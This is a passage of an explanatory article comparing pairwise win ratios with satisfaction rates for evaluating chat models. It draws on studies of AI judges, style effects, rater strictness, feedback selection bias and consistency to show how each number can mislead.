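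| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20% |

On the first four, the rank correlation was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was lower on SimpleQA, where the judge itself answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly.

However, the judges were AI models, mainly gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The researchers also asked the judge which answer it was more confident was *correct*, while Arena visitors vote for whichever answer they think is better. Asking about correctness should reduce the influence of a warm tone. In the early Arena votes that Li and colleagues studied, people also seemed less sensitive to severe errors than GPT-4-Turbo was. So the study shows that pairwise comparison can recover an accuracy ranking, but not that human votes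 do.

Remeli and Hardt also had judges mark answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, which is close to a satisfaction rate for accuracy. With capable judges, this worked about as well as comparison. With a weak judge, gpt-oss-20b, single marks on SimpleQA put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as comparison did. Single marks from another weak judge, Microsoft's phi-4, did even worse, largely because it marked most refusals to guess as incorrect, which penalised models that declined to guess when they didn't know the answer. But with a third weak judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, single marks worked better than comparison.

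### The "echo" finding

In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were correct or both were wrong. Correctness can't decide these comparisons, but the more accurate model still tended to win them. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a fault they call echo, in which a model keeps generating text after its final answer. It may repeat "The answer is 42" many times, or make up new questions and answer them.

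The researchers tested the effect by adding echo to answers that didn't have it. Before the change, OpenAI's o3, the judge, preferred the first answer in 65% of 500 pairs. This fell to 29% when they added echo to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. Echo had no clear effect on 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer.

Echo was more common in wrong answers, and its frequency varied widely between models. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o never echoed, while Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, echoed in 97.8% of its answers. A judge that penalised echo therefore favoured the more accurate models, even on questions where their answers were no more accurate.

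This explains how the rankings could match accuracy so well when correctness decided fewer than half of the comparisons. It also shows how a model could win more often without becoming more accurate. If a developer only trained an echoing model to stop echoing, users would be glad of the change and the model's win ratio would improve on all the questions where both models are right or both are wrong, even though it would know nothing new.

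Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had tuned to win comparisons. They also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring these for GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered the rank correlation slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82. Both correlations are on a stricter scale than the one above.

### Human votes on ten models with the same origin

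Huang and colleagues' contest, RSI Arena, provides similar evidence from human voters. In autumn 2026, its ten AI agents started from the same NVIDIA base model. The researchers scored each trained model on 12 benchmarks, using a scale on which the base model was 0% and NVIDIA's own finished chat model was 100%. The first round's human ratings are based on 795 votes.

Across ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, so models that did better on tests also tended to win more votes. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Median answer length predicted the ratings about as well, with a correlation of 0.78.

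Style control, which adjusts ratings for length and formatting, narrowed the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated agent models from 365 points to 208. The top model's expected share of votes against the bottom one fell from 89% to 77%, counting ties as half. A large part of the gap was therefore associated with length and formatting, but more than half of it remained. The ratings' correlation with the benchmarks hardly changed, and was 0.72 after the adjustment.

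Some kinds of benchmark matched the human ratings much more closely than others. WildBench, in which an AI judge rates chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with them, while AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, had a correlation of only 0.10. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on AIME, against 21.7 for NVIDIA's model with its reasoning mode off, yet voters ranked it eighth of ten. It sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of space and the site had to make it give a final answer. Its strength in mathematics was little help to people who asked about something else and got a rushed reply.

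After the first round, the agents received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve them. If votes simply measured capability, the models that gained most with voters should also have gained most on the benchmarks. Across the ten models, the two changes were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19. Four models show how differently they could move:

| Agent that trained the model | Rating relative to NVIDIA's model | Benchmark progress | Median answer in tokens |
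|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 points | +4 points | 61 to 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 points | +1 point | 326 to 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 points | −18 points | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 points | +11 points | 519 to 305 |

The DeepSeek agent's model is the closest recent parallel to the imitators of 2023, because its rating rose sharply while its benchmark results barely changed. But in the first round, a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, so many users probably needed more than they got. A fuller answer can be a real improvement even if it uses only information the model already had.

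Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so length wasn't the only way to win votes. The agents had also seen complaints about needless refusals, repetition and answers that stopped too soon. One agent still concluded that length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write more.

The MiniMax agent's model won more votes while its benchmark scores fell, but most of the drop came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final "Answer:" line that the scoring program needs, up from 80 in the first round. Benchmark scores, like votes, depend partly on presentation, so a model's score can fall even if it knows as much as before.

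### Why votes can track ability and still mislead

These results fit together if a model's rating depends on both its capability and its style. Suppose each part adds some number of rating points, and that the two are independent. If capability varies between models with a standard deviation of σ<sub>c</sub> and style with σ<sub>s</sub>, the correlation between capability and rating is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

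Suppose style affects ratings independently of capability, with a standard deviation of 60 points. Across models ranging from tiny to the best available, capability might have a standard deviation of 200, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between capability and overall rating. Among close rivals it might be 40, and the correlation falls to 0.55, even though voters care about style just as much.

The same holds for a single pair of models. With these numbers, a model that is 300 points more capable than the other will almost never be rated lower, while one that is only 30 points more capable will be rated lower 36% of the time. Remeli and Hardt's models ranged widely, from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4, so most pairs were easy to rank. Huang and colleagues' models all came from one base model, which left more room for style to affect the ranking.

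Tuning for votes violates the assumption that style varies by chance. A developer who adds 150 points of appeal to one model can put it above rivals that are up to 150 points more capable. If the other 49 models on the leaderboard stay the same, the correlation between rating and capability will hardly change. A high correlation across a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about any one model, especially if its developer had a reason to tune it for votes.

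Checking each answer separately can show whether a model won narrowly because its answers were more factually accurate. When Microsoft did this for MAI-Thinking-1's narrow win over Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found no clear difference in factuality. Someone choosing between the two to answer factual questions would therefore learn more from a test with an answer key than from the win ratio.

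## How can a satisfaction rate mislead?

A satisfaction rate doesn't depend on another model's answers, but it can be too coarse to tell good models apart. It also changes with how strict the raters are, which prompts are chosen, which users respond, and which of its possible answers a model happens to give.

### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose model A satisfies a rater on 480 of 500 prompts (96%) and model B on 485 of the same prompts (97%). This gap could be luck, even if B satisfied the rater on every prompt where A did and on five more. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. If the models failed on entirely different prompts, chance would do so about half the time. With separate prompts for each model, detecting a real one-point gap 90% of the time would take about 7,100 prompts per model.

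The gap could still matter if it were real. B fails 15 times to A's 20, a quarter fewer, which would mean 10,000 fewer bad answers a day on a service that gives a million.

More prompts would eventually reveal that difference, but if B's developer improved all 485 passing answers from adequate to excellent, B's rate would still be 97%.

AI judges have a similar problem even when they score on a longer scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 judge models two answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had them score each answer separately. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in 42.5%. On the 1-to-10 scale, it tied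 them in 27.1%.

The scores also varied when a judge read the same answer again. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues got finer distinctions by asking the judge whether an answer was good and recording the probability it assigned to "yes". Two answers can both get a yes, one at 99% and the other at 80%. With most judges, this method matched or beat ordinary scores at picking the preferred answer. It did worse than ordinary scores at reproducing ratings on a five-point scale.

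These results are about AI judges, and people may spread their scores more widely. In FLASK, a set of human ratings that the researchers also used, 2,001 scores averaged 3.81 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.10. People scored generously, but the spread suggests that they used much of the scale.

### The standard moves

Many studies collect ratings from 1 to 5 and then choose a cutoff for "satisfactory". *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) puts the cutoff at 3. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) puts it at 4 and describes a 3 as an answer that meets part of the need but has obvious shortcomings. Suppose 300 of 500 answers score 4 or 5, 150 score 3, and 50 score 1 or 2. The satisfaction rate is 90% with the first cutoff and 60% with the second.

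The wording of the question can have the same effect. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a study of coding assistants that do unnecessary work, asks developers how satisfied they are and whether they would accept the output as it is. A score of 4, "satisfied", allows for a minor correction. A developer could therefore be satisfied with a piece of code but not accept it as it is, so the satisfaction rate may be higher than the acceptability rate for the same work.

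Raters also differ in strictness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, summarises more than a century of education research on this. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about 4% of pass-or-fail results, four times the gap between satisfaction rates of 96% and 97%. Some of those changes would cancel out in an overall pass rate, because lenient examiners pass people whom strict ones would fail. They don't cancel out if one company hires stricter raters than another.

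Raters' expectations can also rise over time. In the threshold model from earlier, a chat model whose answers average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, satisfies raters 93.3% of the time when the threshold is 0. If the threshold rises to 0.5, the same answers satisfy them only 84.1% of the time. If the developer then raises the average to 2, the rate returns to 93.3%, and a chart of satisfaction over time would show no progress.

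Users of chat models have plausibly become stricter, since a coherent poem from a computer impressed people more in 2022 than it does now. Satisfaction rates alone can't show how much stricter, because stricter users and worse answers both lower the rate. For the same reason, a drop from 90% one year to 85% in a later year doesn't show that a model got worse.

### Easy prompts raise every model's rate

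A satisfaction rate depends on how many of the test requests are easy. Suppose model A satisfies raters on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. Its rate is 91.5% if 90% of the requests are easy, but 77.5% if only half are. Model B is better on both kinds, satisfying raters on 96% of easy requests and 65% of hard ones, but its rate on the evenly split test is 80.5%. If A's developer published its rate from the mostly easy test and B's developer published its rate from the evenly split one, B would seem to be the worse model.

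Tests with answer keys show how large the effect of prompt choice can be. For the same 21 models, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports median accuracy of 93.8% on GSM8K's school mathematics, 84.0% on the harder MATH-500, and 2.9% on SimpleQA's factual questions. Satisfaction rates would probably vary less, because people might be satisfied with some of the wrong answers. But the choice of questions clearly affects these scores more than any plausible difference between two leading models would.

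In a live product, users choose the prompts, and their choices can change when the model does. People who find that a new version can handle a tax return may start asking it about tax returns. The satisfaction rate could then fall even though the model improved, because it now gets harder prompts.

### Who presses the button

Most users of a chat product never rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. The 372 users in the sample had about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed products, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to respond on some topics as on others.

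Few responses would be enough if they came from a random sample. The trouble is that a user's opinion of an answer can affect whether they rate it. If *q* is the true share of satisfied users, and a satisfied user is *k* times as likely to give a rating as a dissatisfied one, then

$$\text{recorded satisfaction rate} = \frac{qk}{qk + (1 - q)}$$

Here is the recorded rate when 90% of users are really satisfied:

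| How likely satisfied users are to respond | Recorded rate |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as likely as dissatisfied users | 47% |
| One-fifth as likely | 64% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| Twice as likely | 95% |

The number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting a million more clicks would only make the wrong figure more precise. The first row is also plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulated feedback in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

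Customer service seems to have the opposite bias. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 support conversations from one month at a consumer-goods company, some with an automated chat assistant and others by phone. Customers rated only 537, about 6%. To estimate satisfaction in the rest, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read every transcript and predict a score from 1 to 5. The predicted scores averaged 3.62 for conversations that customers had rated and 2.91 for those they hadn't.

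The paper sometimes calls 2.91 the average for all conversations, but combining the two groups gives about 2.95. The surveyed customers' average rating therefore overstates satisfaction by about 0.67 points rather than 0.71, still a large gap on a five-point scale.

Both averages are based on GPT-4.1's predictions, so they are only as reliable as those predictions. The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the ratings that customers gave in the chat, and the errors against those ratings averaged almost zero. But the researchers could check the predictions only for customers who had left a rating. If GPT-4.1 scores unhappy or unfinished conversations too low, part of the gap is an error. The averages also combine chats with phone calls, and satisfaction and response rates may differ between the two. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores, so they have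 a commercial interest in showing that surveys miss something.

The study is good evidence that people who leave ratings can differ from people who don't, but the 0.7-point gap doesn't transfer to chat models. Someone who contacts customer service usually has a problem already, and the survey comes at the end, when those who gave up may have left. But a chatbot user can press a thumbs-down button as soon as an answer annoys them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that thumbs ratings may over-represent problematic conversations, which would lower the recorded rate instead of raising it.

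The same study describes a problem with comparing thumbs-up rates over time. As models improve, basic failures may prompt fewer ratings, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of them. The rate could then change because different people are responding.

When a survey goes to a known number of people, it is possible to calculate how much the missing replies could change the result. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), GitHub asked about 200 of the most active users of its Copilot coding assistant whether a new model had improved the suggestions. Of the 25 who replied, three had noticed an improvement and 22 had noticed no difference. The share of everyone surveyed who noticed an improvement could be anywhere from roughly 1.5%, if none of the other 175 or so did, to 89%, if all of them did. The researchers say that the replies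 don't establish a result for all users.

Companies can partly correct for missing replies by giving more weight to groups that rarely respond. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) does this with raking, which adjusts the weights until the respondents resemble all users on known characteristics. If beginners are half of all users but a tenth of respondents, raking gives their ratings more weight. It can't help if satisfied beginners respond more often than dissatisfied ones, because the company doesn't know how satisfied the beginners who don't respond are. Asking a random sample of users is better, although some will still decline.

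### One good answer doesn't show reliability

A rater usually sees one answer to each prompt, and a satisfaction rate based on one answer per prompt can't distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on any prompt. Suppose two models both have a satisfaction rate of 97%. The first always fails on the same 3% of prompts and never on the others, while the second has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Someone who asks the same question every week for a year has a 3% chance of getting bad answers from the first model, in which case every answer will be bad. With the second model, they have a 79% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

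*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The same five models averaged 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model got every variant right across repeated attempts.

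The stricter measure also separated the models better. The top five were within about two points of each other on a single try, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when the test required consistency. Each could get every family right at least some of the time, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong in four tries, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how often a model lets people down in ordinary use. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so someone who never uploads pictures would probably see fewer failures. The exam also measures correctness, which can differ from satisfaction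 because a user who doesn't count the mugs may be satisfied with the wrong number.

Small changes in wording have a similar effect on text questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares models' answers to the original GSM8K problems with their answers to reworded versions. The median model failed at least one reworded version of 18% of the problems it had originally solved. But it also solved at least one reworded version of 64% of the problems it had originally failed, so a single bad answer is weak evidence too.

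The original wording didn't consistently favour or harm the models, so one try per prompt can still give a fair estimate of the average. But a rate of 97% doesn't mean the model will answer 97% of questions correctly every time someone asks them.

### Yes-or-no raters can respond to style too

A rater who sees only one answer can't be swayed by how it looks next to another, but can still like or dislike its presentation. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, presented at the dialogue systems conference SIGDIAL, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied what correlates with satisfaction. They hired 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot and decide whether iTrust, a medical records system built for testing, met 148 requirements from the US health privacy law.

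The programmers rated their agreement with Copilot's verdict, its reasoning and the code locations it cited. Their average ratings ranged from 3.27 to 3.34 out of 4, which the researchers summarise as 91% to 94% agreement. But Copilot's verdicts did poorly against the right answers, which two experts had worked out separately, with an F1 score of 0.381. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

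Copilot's F1 score for code locations was 0.203. The study also reports that about 15% of the locations Copilot gave were right and that it found about 14% of the right ones, which would normally give an F1 of about 0.15. Its accuracy is low on either figure, and the programmers evidently missed many errors.

The researchers then used a regression to look for features of the conversations that predicted scores on a satisfaction survey. Three remained after they removed the features that weren't statistically significant:

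| Feature | Change in satisfaction, in standard deviations, for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Words per response | −0.58 |
| Turns that gave information | −0.49 |
| Turns in which the assistant took the initiative | +0.42 |

Longer responses were associated with lower satisfaction, although they usually do better in side-by-side votes. Programmers who need to check a specific requirement may have less patience for long answers than visitors to a leaderboard. Taking the initiative could count as substance as much as style, since an assistant that suggests a useful next step does more of the job.

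Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being correct doesn't drive satisfaction, because their measure of task success dropped out of the regression. With only 32 conversations and 21 candidate features, they had too little data to support that conclusion. All 21 features together explained about 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but 21 columns of random numbers would explain about 68% on average. Task success was also the last feature removed, and in so small a sample a real effect could easily miss significance. The study suggests that presentation affects satisfaction, but it doesn't show how much, or whether correctness matters less. It also measured satisfaction with survey scores for whole conversations, not yes-or-no verdicts on single answers.

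The customer service study has some evidence that people can give a bad rating to a polished assistant that doesn't help them. Hong and Potteiger read the 83 chats in which GPT-4.1's prediction was at least two points away from the customer's rating. In 23 of them, the assistant was courteous and fluent but didn't finish what the customer had asked for. GPT-4.1 predicted a good score, and the customer gave a bad one. One customer asked where to buy a product, got general guidance instead, and gave a 1 where GPT-4.1 had predicted a 4.

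In 29 other chats, customers were happier than predicted although the assistant hadn't solved their problem. One customer whose order had arrived incomplete gave a 5 after the assistant took down the details. That customer was presumably rating the service, but a company might take the score as a sign that the problem was solved. A few ratings were noise. One customer called the assistant "very helpful" but gave it a 1, explaining that they had just wanted to press something.

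The researchers chose these chats because the customer and GPT-4.1 disagreed, so the chats can't show how often a polite manner won over both.

### Making the rate more trustworthy

Written criteria deal with the moving standard most directly. Raters can judge whether the answer is correct, does everything the user asked and needs no changes before use, instead of whether they are "satisfied". *ParanoiaEval* and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* describe every score on their scales for this reason. But criteria alone don't make people agree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites a study in which 28 graders marked programming work with the same written criteria. Their agreement was close to zero, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again.

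Anchor examples, a few borderline answers with agreed verdicts, can help because raters may otherwise interpret "needs no changes" differently. A company can also mix 200 old answers into each year's test without telling the raters which they are. If raters passed 180 of them last year and pass only 160 this year, they have become stricter by about ten percentage points on those answers. A similar fall in the new model's satisfaction rate may then reflect stricter rating rather than a worse model.

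Comparing models is safer when the same people judge all of them. Suppose a strict rater passes 80% of model A's answers and 85% of model B's, while a lenient rater passes 94% and 96%. If the lenient rater judges only A and the strict one judges only B, A appears to lead by 94% to 85%, even though both raters pass a larger share of B's answers when they judge both models. If both raters judge both models, the averages are 87% for A and 90.5% for B. Using the same raters makes the ranking fairer, but the rates still depend on how strict those raters are.

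Harder prompts lower the rates and leave more room for good models to differ. But they also make the result less representative of everyday use, so a company that wants to know how satisfied its users are still needs a random sample of ordinary requests. Hard prompts also get easier as models improve. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs in May and June 2026 by testing models available then, and by November the best models passed nearly all of them on a single try. Rojas reports that Google is now inviting the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong. These will keep the exam difficult, but scores on a later version won't be directly comparable with the current ones.

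## What do the two numbers show when they are reported together?

A satisfaction rate and a win ratio for the same models can together show whether one model leads because it fails less often or because people prefer its answers when both models' answers are satisfactory. This requires using the same judges and prompts for both measures. In most studies that report both kinds of measure, the judge or the prompts differ between them, so a disagreement between the numbers can have several causes.

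### The Tülu study

In an early example, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained Meta's LLaMA base models on public collections of requests and answers. They trained the Tülu models on a mixture of human-written material and answers from OpenAI's models. They also trained a 65-billion-parameter model, called the human-data model below, on the human-written part alone.

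Eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 requests. They saw two answers at a time, without model names, and could look things up. They first marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it did what the request asked, contained no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then rated one answer as clearly or slightly more helpful than the other, or called a tie.

On a sample of 119 examples, two raters had an agreement of 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on the comparison, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. The yes-or-no question seems easier to agree on, but raters also agree on it more often by chance. If both raters approved 80% of answers at random, their agreement would be 0.68. If both picked each answer 40% of the time at random and called a tie the other 20%, their agreement on the comparison would be 0.52. Under these assumptions,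 the two questions are closer in reliability than they appear from the raw agreement.

In pairwise comparisons, people preferred ChatGPT to Tülu 65B, and Tülu 65B to both Tülu 7B and the human-data model. In all three pairs, the preferred model also had the higher acceptability score.

The disagreement involves a pair that people never compared, Tülu 7B and the human-data model. GPT-4 had compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003 on 805 requests that include the 332. Tülu 7B had the higher win rate, although people found more of the human-data model's answers acceptable. Tests with answer keys also favoured the human-data model:

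| Measure | Tülu 7B | Human-data model, 65B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 win rate against Davinci-003 | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Acceptability to human raters | Lower | Higher |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 38.5 | 54.8 |
| Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) | 43.5 | 58.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten tries) | 29.1 | 44.6 |

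GPT-4's tendency to favor long answers probably explains part of the reversal. Among 13-billion-parameter models trained on different collections, the win rate with GPT-4 as judge correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues also built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more unique tokens. Across all their models, a linear fit based on the dummy judge's win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

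They don't believe that GPT-4 judged answers only by length, and the correlation doesn't show that it did. Training answers in two of the largest human-written collections averaged 31 and 53 tokens, compared with 358 in a collection of chats that users had shared online. A model that answers a request for a travel plan in 31 tokens may deserve to lose. Still, GPT-4's votes didn't reflect some large differences in skill. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on worked reasoning scored 40.0 in school mathematics and won 6.0% of its comparisons, while one trained on human-written conversations scored 15.0 and won 58.1%.

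The Tülu reversal is weaker evidence about the two kinds of question than it first appears, because the judge and part of the prompt set changed along with the question. When the same people judged the same answers both ways, the two measures agreed on all three pairs. People might also have preferred Tülu 7B to the human-data model while accepting fewer of its answers, but only a human comparison of those two models could show that. The raters also saw both answers while judging acceptability, which can change their verdicts. All of these models are now far out of date.

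### When both numbers favour the same model

Li and Wu's role-play system, from November 2026, did better on both measures. They tested 50 fictional characters on five base models and ran two 100-round conversations for each combination. Another AI played the character's partner. People compared the old and new systems in a separate blind test.

The two results agree, but they mostly measure different improvements. Suppose each comparison covered a single reply, sampled the same way as in the error count, and people always preferred a reply without an error. The old system made errors in 14% of replies, so those errors could explain at most 14 wins per 100 comparisons. The new system won 49, so at least 35 of its wins would come from pairs where both replies had errors or neither did. If people compared longer stretches of conversation, errors could explain more of the wins, because a longer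 stretch is more likely to contain one.

An experiment on how chat models learn shows what each number adds even when they agree. Developers usually train a base model on requests paired with answers. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, left out the requests and trained on the answers alone. Three undergraduates marked answers to 805 requests as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable, and also chose the more helpful answer from each pair. Separately, GPT-4 compared the two kinds of model, with an adjustment for length. These are the averages for Google's Gemma 2 over three sets of training data:

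| Size of model | Acceptable answers, trained on answers alone | Acceptable answers, trained on pairs | GPT-4 win rate for training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 84% | 90% | 37.6% |
| 9 billion parameters | 90% | 97% | 40.0% |

Both measures favour ordinary training, though the students' own preferences were closer to even. The share of acceptable answers was six points higher for the larger model trained on answers alone than for the smaller one, but its win rate was only 2.4 points higher because its opponent had improved too. The win rates alone therefore show little of that improvement. Although 90% of the larger model's answers were acceptable, GPT-4 still preferred the other model's answers most of the time, which the satisfaction rate alone doesn't show.

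Ordinary training's lead came from both style and substance. An and colleagues read some of the comparisons and found that models trained on pairs occasionally used a more suitable format, such as a numbered list for a brainstorming request. They also ran a test that breaks each request into separate requirements. The 9-billion-parameter model met 79% of them after ordinary training and 74% after training on answers alone. This test can detect a missed instruction even when a rater would call the whole answer acceptable.

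### When wins rise and satisfaction doesn't

*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) compares a Tamil chat model released in October 2026 with the preview version that the public had tried earlier that month. An AI judge read both versions' answers to 100 new prompts. It preferred the released version on 52 and the preview on 23, and had no preference on 25, which gives a win ratio of 69% excluding ties. On another 50 everyday prompts, graded one answer at a time in three passes, the released version gave 25 usable answers and the preview gave 24.

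A ceiling effect can't explain this, since half the answers failed. Raters judged the released version's answers unusable 74 times, and in 61 of those cases they found a factual error. For example, it answered "knife" when asked for the two-bladed tool that cuts paper. Neither version did better than guessing on a Tamil test of academic subjects. Kumaresan and colleagues suggest that the new training did more to improve how the model answers than to improve its knowledge.

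Their explanation fits the evidence, though "how it answers" covers substance as well as style, because it includes following the request. The released version also translates from English into Tamil better than the preview, so it improved in at least one skill that users would value.

The test of usable answers was also too small to rule out a real improvement. The two versions got different verdicts on only 13 prompts, seven in favour of the released version and six in favour of the preview. The split would have to be at least 11 to 2 to be statistically significant. That would be an 18-point gap in usable answers, so a real ten-point improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The two tests also used different prompts, and the released version may have improved more on the kinds of request in the comparison set.

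*The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of a model that answers queries at the top of Baidu's search results, and the result depended on who judged. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, while people graded them one at a time on separate scales for quality and satisfaction. People could lower an answer's satisfaction grade if it was too long or badly laid out, even if its content met the main need.

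One version had gone through RLHF, a common training method that uses people's choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 gave it a 71% win rate against the version without this training, but people's satisfaction scores were about the same for both. Jiang and colleagues also derived human wins and losses from the quality grades and found no significant difference there either. The Tamil study found the same pattern, but here people gave the satisfaction scores and GPT-4 chose the winners, so the mismatch may be due entirely to how GPT-4 judges answers.

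The Baidu team then trained the RLHF version further on records of what search users had clicked, liked and disliked. In one approach, they trained a classifier to predict these reactions and rewarded the model for answers that the classifier predicted users would like. Based on the human quality grades, the resulting model won 22% of comparisons with the RLHF version, lost 15% and tied the rest, for a win ratio of 59%, but its satisfaction scores were worse.

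People supplied both measures this time, so a change from human to AI judge can't explain why they disagree. The classifier-trained model had both the highest win rate and the highest loss rate of the comparisons, which would fit a model whose quality varies more from prompt to prompt. However, its lead in wins only came close to statistical significance. The wins came from separate quality grades rather than side-by-side choices, so the disagreement is between two ways of grading single answers. Only the satisfaction scale explicitly takes layout into account, so here it measures style more than the win rate does, and substance less.

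### Comparisons in which both answers are bad

A pairwise test can record some failures on its own if raters can mark both answers as bad. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gave raters this option when testing models that play US Supreme Court justices so that lawyers can practise answering questions. Human annotators read part of a real hearing and two possible next questions. They chose the more realistic question, called a tie or marked both as bad. Some of the questions came from the real justices.

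The published rates imply 152 comparisons for each system. These are the counts for three of the AI systems and for the real justices:

| Source of the questions | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both bad | Published win rate | Win ratio, W/(W+L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 72 | 31 | 25 | 24 | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 46 | 31 | 13 | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools | 62 | 41 | 26 | 23 | 49.3% | 60.2% |
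| Real justices | 46 | 55 | 33 | 18 | 41.1% | 45.5% |

Gemini with tools won most often, but 15.8% of its comparisons ended in "both bad", compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o. That gap of 11 comparisons is about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. A lawyer who wants the best practice questions might choose Gemini, while one who mainly wants to avoid unrealistic questions might choose GPT-4o.

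The share of "both bad" verdicts can miss some of a system's failures. If one system asks an unrealistic question and its opponent asks a worse one, the annotator may record a win for the first system. The share also depends on the opponents, since a bad question counts only when the other question is bad too. Judging each question separately would avoid both problems.

The published win rate gives half credit for a tie and none for "both bad", so it mixes the two measures. This scoring puts GPT-4o slightly ahead of Gemini without tools. If "both bad" counted as an ordinary tie, Gemini would lead 56.9% to 55.3%. A reader who has all four counts can see why the order changes.

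The real justices' low win rate doesn't mean the models understand the law better. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the real remarks were neutral comments on procedure, whereas they had told the models to probe the lawyer's argument. The annotators also judged realism, which is only part of what makes a practice question useful.

### Four patterns

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one. In this table, "wins up" means the new version wins more comparisons than it loses, and "wins flat" means it wins about as many as it loses.

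| Wins | Satisfaction | Likely readings | A check that would help decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Fewer failures and better answers, or a style that raters like in both tests | Check answers against known facts | Li and Wu's role-play system |
| Up | Flat | Better style, better substance in answers that already passed, gains and losses that cancel out, or too few prompts | Check accuracy separately and add harder prompts | The Tamil model of Kumaresan and colleagues |
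| Up | Down | Better answers to most prompts but more failures on the rest, or attractive answers with errors | Read the answers where only the old version passed | The classifier-trained model of Jiang and colleagues |
| Flat | Up | Fewer failures but less appealing answers elsewhere, or more lenient raters | Compare only answers that both passed, and rate the old answers again | Baidu's other approach, with GPT-4 as the judge |

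Baidu's other approach used the same user records, but trained the model against a second model that classified combinations of query, answer and user reaction as real or fake. GPT-4's comparisons showed no significant difference between the resulting model and the RLHF version, but people's satisfaction scores improved by 9%. When human quality grades decided the winner, the new model won 19% of comparisons and lost 6%. The example fits the last row only because GPT-4 chose the winners, and would belong in the first row with human judges.

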